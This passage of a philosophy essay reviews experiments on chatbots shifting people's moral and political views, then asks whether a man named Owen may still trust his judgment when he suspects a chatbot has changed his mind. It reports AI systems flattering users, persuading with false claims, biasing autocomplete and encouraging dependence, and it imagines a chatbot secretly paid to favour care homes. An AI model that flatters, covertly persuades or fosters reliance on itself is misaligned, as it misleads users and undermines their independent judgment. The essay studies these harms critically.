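The study is small, and some ratings could have moved without the chatbot's influence. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle. The average change in the neutral conversations might not reveal this tendency, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

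Chatbots may also affect how people approach moral questions in general. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes an experiment with about 270 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot programmed with deontological principles, which emphasise duties and rules. Afterwards, these participants' deontological leanings were 0.77 standard deviations stronger than a control group's, enough to move an average person past roughly three-quarters of that group. Talking to a utilitarian chatbot made people 0.67 standard deviations more utilitarian but did not make them less deontological.

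In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of an online forum post about a dispute. The forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either endorsed the writer's conduct or agreed with the forum. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves about two points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who read the other reply.

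In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made the chatbot sycophantic for some people and not for others. People who got the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right than the others, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The conflicts were fairly minor, and the study measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. It also only compared the two chatbots, so it does not show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the other chatbot making people more self-critical.

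### Political opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI system.

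The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, raised it by about 8 points, even though they had chosen the topics and spent hours preparing. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

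All these participants had agreed to take part in a paid study. Few people would otherwise read a stranger's political arguments for a quarter of an hour.

An AI system can also change opinions without arguing with anyone. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) asked 2,582 people to write about public issues while an assistant offered to complete their sentences. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers biased the suggestions towards one side, and the writers' attitudes in a later survey moved towards that side. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, this happened even to people who saw the suggestions but used none of them.

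Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a change of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If that is right, the change is about an eighth of the scale, similar to the other study's 13 points out of 100, although the two studies used different issues and comparisons.

### Whether people were responding to reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to distinguish being persuaded by an adviser's reasons from deferring to the adviser, using everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. In their first study, a language model wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from a human philosopher. People considered the supposed human advisers more trustworthy but followed both kinds of adviser equally. In the second study, the chatbot first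 gave some people sensible advice and others irrelevant advice, but this didn't affect how much they followed its later advice either.

In the third study, the chatbot gave good reasons, absurd reasons, or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons seemed to make the recommendation less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice if it seems good enough, without paying much attention to the adviser's record.

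Another explanation is that people supplied the reasons themselves. People already know why they should pick up litter, so a chatbot's recommendation to do so might only remind them of those reasons. This would be closer to persuasion by reasons than to deference. An experiment using dilemmas in which the reasons were unfamiliar would better distinguish the two.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. AI systems made about 37, but only about 12 when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the human debaters. With this restriction, the systems were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

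False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and with about as strong a feeling of having learned something. People who change their minds after hearing more evidence are in a sense responding to reasons, but these participants did not separate good reasons from bad ones, at least when the reasons depended on facts they could not check during the conversation. This part of the evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the accuracy of the claims at random.

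Cheng's experiment with real conflicts randomly assigned some people to a sycophantic chatbot. The two groups should have been equally at fault on average, so fault cannot explain why the group with the sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced that they were right. The experiment does not establish which group judged better, because nobody outside the conflicts heard both sides. However, the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so it may have misled people by leaving reasons out.

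In the autocomplete experiment, a suggested sentence can contain a reason, and someone who rejects the wording may still remember the idea. So the influence may not bypass reasons entirely, although this experiment looks most like a case of that because nobody asked the assistant for an argument. Comparing suggestions that give reasons with suggestions that only take sides would show how much the reasons matter.

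Talking to an AI system can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Landes and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and others, published in 2024, in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it briefly with ChatGPT. Their belief in it fell by 20% on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that in experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, also led by Costello, which found that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. So a person who was convinced by a conversation can't tell from that alone whether it corrected or misled her.

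### Noticing the influence, and being warned about it

Krügel and colleagues found that people underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had affected them. In the autocomplete study, most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased, and Science News Explores reports that three-quarters called them "reasonable and balanced". Hackenburg's participants rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", but their ratings were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05).

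In both of Cheng's experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic system more, and were more willing to use it again. The Transmitter reports that they often described sycophantic systems as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The evidence from Teng's study is weaker. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. But someone can like a chatbot and still notice that it is trying to change her mind.

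Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people about the bias, either before or after they wrote. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" and that attitudes still shifted. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a person who knows that an assistant is biased still has to work out which of her thoughts it has affected and by how much. Christensen's interviewer had the same difficulty when the psychologist told him that he misjudged people with certain accents.

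Telling people only that advice comes from an AI system does not seem to help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones but still tended to shift their judgments towards the AI advice.

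Knowing where advice comes from can affect whether people say they prefer it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people who had already seen that the AI advice was good preferred it in 47% of dilemmas when they knew its source and in 53.7% when they did not. But people can prefer a human adviser without resisting an artificial one. Landes's participants followed advice from a source they considered less trustworthy.

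As a precaution, Naaman writes down what he thinks before he asks an AI system for help, according to Science News Explores. This at least gives him something to compare his later opinion with.

### How long the effects last

Several studies questioned people again later:

| Study | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political opinions after talking to AI | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
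| The same study, after talking to a human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| The same study, share of a £1 bonus donated after talking to AI | 21.3 percentage points | None detectable after about 4½ months |
| Teng and colleagues, ratings the chatbot tried to lower | Down 0.50 out of 9 | Down 0.67 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues, ratings the chatbot tried to raise | Up 1.25 | Up 1.48 after two weeks |
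| Costello and others, belief in a conspiracy theory | Down 20% | No significant change after two months |

Teng and colleagues describe their effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those people gave straight after the conversation. In Hackenburg's study, about 85% of the effect on political opinions had gone by the follow-up, but these people had discussed each proposal only once or a few times. Someone who consults the same chatbot every day might never have ten months for the effect to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things researchers still need to test.

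### Ordinary use

The persuasion experiments used systems instructed to change people's minds, which most chatbots are not. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. A language model read and classified the conversations to protect users' privacy.

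Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They counted a conversation as a severe risk to value judgments if the user systematically handed over moral questions to Claude, for example by saying that she trusted only its ethical guidance. Severe risks of each kind occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. The most common was the risk to beliefs, at 0.076%. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have 76,000 that posed a severe risk to beliefs.

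About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried moderate or severe risks, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. When the risk concerned value judgments, users had nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely disagreed with the answer. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks higher than average, which fits Cheng's finding that people prefer flattery.

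Flattery itself seems to be more common than these figures suggest. In a 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models 2,000 forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases, on average, the models said the writer was not at fault. Newer models may behave differently. In feedback from Claude's users, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users, or in which users chose to give feedback.

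The figures from *Who's in Charge?* are rough. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but this is a weak test of accuracy because the scale has only four levels. The study also covers only one chatbot and examines each conversation separately, so it cannot detect gradual changes in a person's opinions over many conversations.

The researchers also looked for actual distortion, as opposed to the risk of it. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and most of these users showed no regret. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then complaining that "it wasn't me". They found no case in which a conversation had clearly distorted someone's value judgments. But their method could detect this only if the user recognised it and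 said so in the same conversation, so it would have missed anyone whose values had changed without their noticing.

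## Whether suspected AI manipulation ends the entitlement

Experiments can show that chatbots change people's opinions, but a particular person can't learn from them whether this has happened to him. Suppose Owen's mother is 84 and growing frail. In January he believed he ought to look after her at home and explained why in a long email to his sister. Since then he has talked to a chatbot most evenings, at first about his mother's medicines and later about how tired he was. By September he believes that grown-up children owe their parents no more than they owe good friends, and that he may move his mother into a care home although she wants to stay. This seems obviously right to him, but then he reads about the experiments and begins to wonder how he came to believe it.

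Owen may have been wrong in January and may now be right. His mother has fallen twice since then, and he has learned what it is like to lift someone out of a bath every night. He wants to know whether he may go on trusting his moral judgment without evidence that it is reliable. Wright developed his theory without AI systems in mind, so applying it to Owen's case extends it.

### Three answers

One answer is that Owen's entitlement ends entirely. If the chatbot has changed his moral sense, the change could affect any moral judgment he makes, including judgments about whether he has been manipulated. So perhaps he should stop trusting moral reflection altogether.

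This would leave Owen unable to do anything about the problem. In *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, Spear (2019) points out that someone who thinks her faculties and her grasp of her situation are all seriously defective can't endorse any of her conclusions as rational, even about what would be good for her. Owen could not conclude that he should keep his mother at home after all, or that he should stop using the chatbot. His evidence also doesn't support such broad doubt, since nothing he has read suggests that he can no longer tell that cruelty is wrong.

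Another answer is that the entitlement lapses only for the affected topic. Spear thinks self-distrust should be proportional to the evidence of malfunction, and sees nothing wrong with preferring someone else's judgment in a limited area, as people do when a friend has better eyesight. This seems more sensible, but it is hard to say where the affected topic ends. Owen and the chatbot talked about his mother's care, but he came away with a general principle about what children owe their parents, which also bears on how he should treat his father-in-law and what he may expect from his own daughter.

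A better test is probably to ask which of Owen's conclusions depend on something he came to accept during the conversations. His belief that he may move his mother does, but his belief that he must not lie to her about it doesn't, since he has held that belief all his life and the chatbot never mentioned it. This test will miss some kinds of influence. In one of the experiments, a conversation changed how much weight people gave to rules and duties in general, and Owen could not discover a change like that by listing the subjects he had discussed.

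The third answer is that the entitlement stands until someone shows that manipulation took place. This fits Wright's first condition, that a person has no sufficient reason to believe that what he trusts is untrue. It also means that nobody can take away Owen's right to trust himself just by hinting that something is wrong with him.

But requiring proof of manipulation would reward manipulators for hiding it well. An accountant with good reason to suspect that someone has altered the books checks them against the bank statements instead of relying on them until she has proof. Owen can make a similar check, and whether he needs to depends on how good his reasons for suspicion are.

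### Possible, general and specific grounds for suspicion

Suppose Owen has only realised that a sufficiently clever system could have changed his values without leaving a trace. This is a bare possibility, like Descartes's evil demon. It gives him no specific reason for misgiving, so on Wright's view he keeps his entitlement. It also favours neither of his opinions, because if an undetectable influence could have produced his September view, another could have produced his January view, long before he had heard of chatbots.

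The experiments give him more than this, because they involved real people who used systems like his and underestimated the effect. But they mainly show that he has probably been influenced, as he would also have been by a conversation with a wise aunt. In Vavova's terms, he needs evidence of error, not just evidence of influence.

General findings about AI influence can be evidence of error when the influence has a known direction. Chatbots tend to take the user's side, and Owen's new view frees his evenings. If he had concluded that he should give up more for his mother, the same findings would hardly count against him.

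*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) suggests how this tendency could build up over months. The article is about people whose delusions grow while they talk to chatbots, and Owen is not deluded, but the process it describes could affect anyone. The chatbot adapts its replies to the user's interpretation of his situation and confirms it. He then trusts the interpretation more and states it more strongly the next evening. A friend or relative would be more likely to raise a doubt. So if the chatbot has agreed with Owen on fifty evenings, he should not count this as fifty separate confirmations.

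Now suppose a newspaper reports that a chain of care homes paid the company behind the chatbot, and prints the secret instructions telling the chatbot to present residential care favourably. This evidence is specific to the chatbot and the topic, and it gives Owen reason to think that the conversations would have pushed him towards his conclusion whether or not it was correct.

Even this does not show that the conclusion is false, or that the instructions caused it. Owen might remember that he changed his mind in April, after his mother's second fall, and first asked the chatbot about care homes in May. But he now has a specific reason to doubt something he had been taking for granted, so he can't simply keep assuming it.

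### Checks that the chatbot could not have influenced

Wright's other condition, from the symposium by Wright and Davies, fails when a more secure check is available, as one was for the dice at Newmarket. Before Owen had any grounds for suspicion, he may have had no check on his moral sense that was more secure than the moral sense itself. Now he has several checks that the chatbot could not have influenced, which makes them more secure in at least that respect, so default trust is no longer enough.

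One is the email he wrote in January, which records his opinion at the time and his reasons for it. His mother had nursed her own mother at home, and he had promised his father he would do the same for her. Owen can check which of these reasons he has since answered and which have merely dropped out of his thinking. If he has not thought about the promise since March, he has overlooked something that matters, whichever view is right.

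The email does not deserve more trust just because it is older. Wright says that when two methods conflict and neither is more secure than the other, we have to admit a stand-off and suspend judgment. Owen's January view may have come from guilt or inexperience, so it isn't enough by itself to reject his September view, but he can use it to decide what to reconsider.

He can also ask his sister, who has never used a chatbot. He should first ask her what she thinks he owes their mother, because starting with the argument that convinced him would expose her to the same influence. Her answer helps to test his conclusion. He should show her the argument only after she has answered, and her response then helps to test the argument itself.

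He can also check the saved conversations. If the chatbot told him that nearly everyone settles happily into a care home within a month, he can look up whether that is true. He can also see whether his mother's wishes ever came up after the first few weeks.

Reading the conversations might show Owen that he did very little of the thinking. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, so a person feels he has an answer without having done the work of judging. If this happened to Owen, he would be trusting the chatbot rather than his own moral reflection, so he could not appeal to an entitlement to trust that reflection. The case for trusting other people by default relied on their having faculties like one's own, and it is far from clear that this case extends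 to a chatbot.

### Arguments that would convince anyone

These checks work better on false claims and missing considerations than on arguments. A small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make an image-recognition program misidentify it, and some writers on AI safety suspect that human moral judgment has similar weak spots. If so, an AI system might produce moral arguments that are wrong but convince almost everyone, even if nobody intended this and the user had only asked for help. Owen's sister would not protect against such an argument, since it would convince her too.

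The computer engineer Wei Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving *metaphilosophy*, which roughly means working out what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good. He thinks this could take at least several decades. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview with him, includes a discussion of whether people have to do this before they can trust AI systems to answer crucial questions about the long-run future.

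Owen's question is smaller, and his mother can't wait several decades for an answer. He can still test his new principle on other cases. For example, he might ask whether he would think the same if his mother were lonely rather than ill, or if his daughter one day applied the principle to him. If it gives answers he cannot accept, he has a reason to doubt it that does not depend on any theory of good reasoning. But if Dai is right, passing such tests should only partly reassure Owen, because his reactions to the other cases may have the same weaknesses.

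### How much confidence Owen should lose

A calculation with invented figures shows how suspicion should affect him. Suppose that, before he thinks about it, it is equally likely that he may move his mother and that he may not. When his judgment is sound, it gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the chatbot has manipulated him, he will conclude that he may move her 95% of the time, whether or not this is true. Call the chance of manipulation *m*. The chance that he will conclude that he may move her is then

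0.9(1 − *m*) + 0.95*m* if it is true, and

0.1(1 − *m*) + 0.95*m* if it is false.

His confidence in the conclusion should be the first figure divided by the sum of the two. If *m* is 20%, this is 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.27), or about 0.77. The last two columns of the table show what happens if he then asks his sister, assuming that she is as good a judge as he is when his judgment is sound, that nobody has manipulated her, and that her mistakes are independent of his:

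| Chance of manipulation | Owen's confidence | If his sister agrees | If she disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

The baker who read the leaflet about her tablets also faced a 20% risk, but her confidence fell only from 90% to 82%. Owen's confidence falls further because the chatbot favours the conclusion he reached, whereas the tablets did not favour any particular conclusion. Reaching that conclusion therefore raises the chance that the chatbot manipulated him from 20% to about 32%. If he had decided, against the chatbot's influence, that he must keep his mother at home, he could be 89% confident of that.

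If manipulation is merely possible, Owen has no reason to put *m* much above zero, so he can ignore the possibility. A 5% chance of manipulation should lower his confidence only slightly. At 50%, he should still think he is more likely to be right than wrong, but his confidence should be only 64%, which is not much for moving his mother against her will.

Even if the chance of manipulation is 50%, his sister's agreement would leave Owen more confident than he would have been on his own with no suspicion. But the assumptions are generous. She grew up with the same parents and may share some of his prejudices, and she lives abroad, so she won't do any of the lifting.

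A more serious problem with the calculation is that Owen has to estimate *m* with the mind he suspects. If months of agreeable conversation have left him thinking the chance is 5% when his evidence supports 50%, he will be 86% confident when he should be 64%. He should not rely on his impression that the chatbot was honest, because people in the experiments were very bad at telling when they had heard false claims. He would do better to rely on the newspaper's report of the instructions and his sister's opinion about whether he has started to sound different.

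### If everyone has used the same system

Owen's best checks depend on people the chatbot has not influenced. Suppose instead that his sister, his friends and his doctor all talk to it every day. In this invented example, there is a 20% chance that it has manipulated all its users on this question and an 80% chance that it has manipulated none of them. If his sister agrees with him, his confidence should rise from 0.77 to only 0.81, compared with 0.97 if she had never used it.

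Asking more people does not help Owen. If nine other users all agree with him, his confidence should be back at 0.77, where it would be if he had asked nobody. Ten people who are each right 90% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, will all be right only about 35% of the time. Ten manipulated people will all give the favoured answer about 60% of the time. So unanimous agreement gives Owen more reason to believe that his conclusion is not an ordinary mistake, but also more reason to suspect manipulation.

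He could turn to books and letters written before chatbots existed. These would be free of the chatbot's influence, but he would have to interpret them with his present judgment, and they reflect the prejudices of their own time. They also contain little about new questions.

An online discussion, *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, raises the deeper difficulty that if people and AI systems live closely together, it will become increasingly hard to work out what people would have valued without AI. Whether a change in values counts as corruption or improvement also depends on the ethical theory used to judge it. Someone who thinks duties to parents are a relic of poorer times, for example, will say the chatbot did Owen good.

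So people who disagree about ethics can't agree on which changes count as corruption by looking at the results. They can still agree that some ways of producing the changes are bad. Someone who welcomes Owen's new opinion can accept that false statistics and secret payments are a bad way to give it to him.

Wright's theory also seems to have the strange implication that a system could restore people's right to trust themselves by manipulating everybody. If the old records are no help, Owen is in the position the baker would be in if the drug had got into the town's water. He has no check more secure than his own reasoning, so he seems to regain his entitlement.

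This is less absurd if an entitlement shows only that a person is thinking responsibly, because nobody is irresponsible for failing to use a check that does not exist. If people had specific evidence that a system had manipulated everyone, they could keep using their moral judgment for lack of anything better, but they should be less confident in it than before. A society could guard against this by making sure that some people never used such systems, as researchers do with a control group.

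### Doubt as a form of manipulation

A person can also use suspicion of AI manipulation to control someone. Owen thinks his mother should move into a care home. The fees would use up most of what she has to leave, and his sister is counting on her half. When he mentions the care home, his sister says, "That isn't you talking, it's the machine." If he believes her, he may abandon a view he reached by thinking carefully about his mother's falls.

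This is called *gaslighting*, after the 1944 film *Gaslight*. In the film, Gregory murders Paula's aunt and later marries Paula so he can search the aunt's house for jewels. When he lights the lamps in the attic, the lights in the rest of the house dim. Paula notices this and hears footsteps overhead, but he tells her she is imagining things. He also makes it look as though she has been hiding things and forgetting about it. She ends up distrusting her own mind, although nothing was wrong with it.

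In *On Gaslighting*, the American philosopher Kate Abramson (2024) argues that a gaslighter wants his victim to be, and to experience herself as, incapable of forming appropriate beliefs, perceptions or emotions. According to Spear, she argued in an earlier article that gaslighters do this more by making demands and implied threats than by claiming to know better. One of her examples was the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*, in which a golfer's fiancé hints that she cannot run her own life and that he may lose interest if she insists on trying.

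Spear thinks this leaves something out. Gregory does give Paula evidence that she is unreliable, although he fabricated it, and she accepts it because she thinks he is a good judge of what is happening. They disagree about whether her faculties are working, so she can't keep trusting both him and herself, and she can't use those faculties to settle the disagreement without arguing in a circle.

Owen has the same difficulty. Someone manipulated by a chatbot and someone wrongly persuaded that a chatbot manipulated them may have very similar experiences. Spear proposes that people in such cases should accept a claim that their judgment is *globally* undermined only if their reasons for accepting it are epistemic, meaning that they make the claim more likely to be true. They should not accept it to keep the peace or save a relationship. He argues that someone who has given up all trust in her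 own judgment can no longer judge whether the peace was worth having.

A diagnosis of early Alzheimer's disease can be an epistemic reason of this kind, especially if friends can name things the patient has recently forgotten. The newspaper's report is also an epistemic reason, though it supports a much narrower doubt. Owen's wish to stop arguing with his sister is not an epistemic reason. Spear admits that the rule won't protect everyone, since a gaslighter as thorough as Gregory can supply what look like excellent epistemic reasons.

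Stark, in *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, identifies two tactics that help distinguish manipulation from honest disagreement. She is writing about women whose accounts of being harmed by men are denied, but the tactics occur in other settings too. "Sidestepping" means dodging the evidence for what someone says, and "displacing" means blaming what they say on a defect in their mind or character. Owen's sister does both, because she ignores the falls and attributes his opinion to the chatbot's effect on him. If she had said, "The chatbot told you that people settle in within a month, but I looked it up and it isn't true," she would have given him a reason he could check.

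It may not matter whether Owen's sister means to control him. Hill (2024), in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*, describes a theory by the philosopher Kirk-Giannini that does not mention a desire for control. Roughly, one person gaslights another when she tells him something that, if true, would give him good reason to think he lacks basic competence in some area, she does not know that it is true, and he gives her word significant weight. By this standard, she could gaslight Owen even if she sincerely believed what she said but was only guessing. That may stretch the word too far, but it is a good reason not to tell people that a machine has taken over their judgment without solid grounds.

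A chatbot could have the same effect. Suppose whenever Owen mentions his guilt about his mother, it replies that guilt distorts people's thinking and that he would do better to let the chatbot weigh things up for him. Some of this may be true, but it would lead him to trust himself less and the chatbot more, when he has no reason to think the chatbot would weigh things up any better. A warning about the chatbot's influence would be easier to trust if it sent him to his old email or a friend rather than back to whoever gave the warning.

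In *Normative Isolation*, Bagnoli (2023) argues that gaslighters isolate their victims, and that third parties can help the victims regain their standing. Owen therefore needs outsiders to help him find out whether the chatbot has misled him and whether his sister's accusation is fair. His sister is a poor judge of the second, but a friend with no stake in the inheritance could help with both.

Doubt can also spread through a whole population. Rietdijk argues in *Post-truth Politics and Collective Gaslighting* that politicians who discredit their critics and deny plain facts can erode people's trust in themselves, until they can't tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. (According to Kirkus Reviews' *On Gaslighting*, Abramson prefers to think of gaslighting as happening between individuals.) Rietdijk's argument seems to apply to public warnings about AI. If people constantly hear that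 chatbots have corrupted everyone's judgment, and nobody tells them how to check their own, they may become easier to manipulate.

Some philosophers would give Owen a further reason to stand firm. As Spear explains, Robert Pasnau holds that self-trust is valuable in itself, so a person who disagrees with an equal may give his own view extra weight. Spear thinks this could justify a victim of gaslighting in continuing to trust herself even against some evidence. This argument would have helped Paula, but it would also help Owen dismiss the newspaper report, and people who have spent months hearing that they are right may be especially ready to use it. Paula had a better reason to stand firm, since she could question her trust in Gregory as well as her trust in herself. Confirmation from a servant who had also seen the lights dim would have helped her more than a principle about the value of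 self-trust.

Owen can give his friend the January email and the saved conversations. Suppose the friend finds that the claim about settling in was false and that the promise to Owen's father had dropped out of consideration, but that the rest of Owen's reasoning makes sense. Owen should then think again about the promise and about how his mother would cope with the move. He would have no reason to stop trusting his judgment about everything else.
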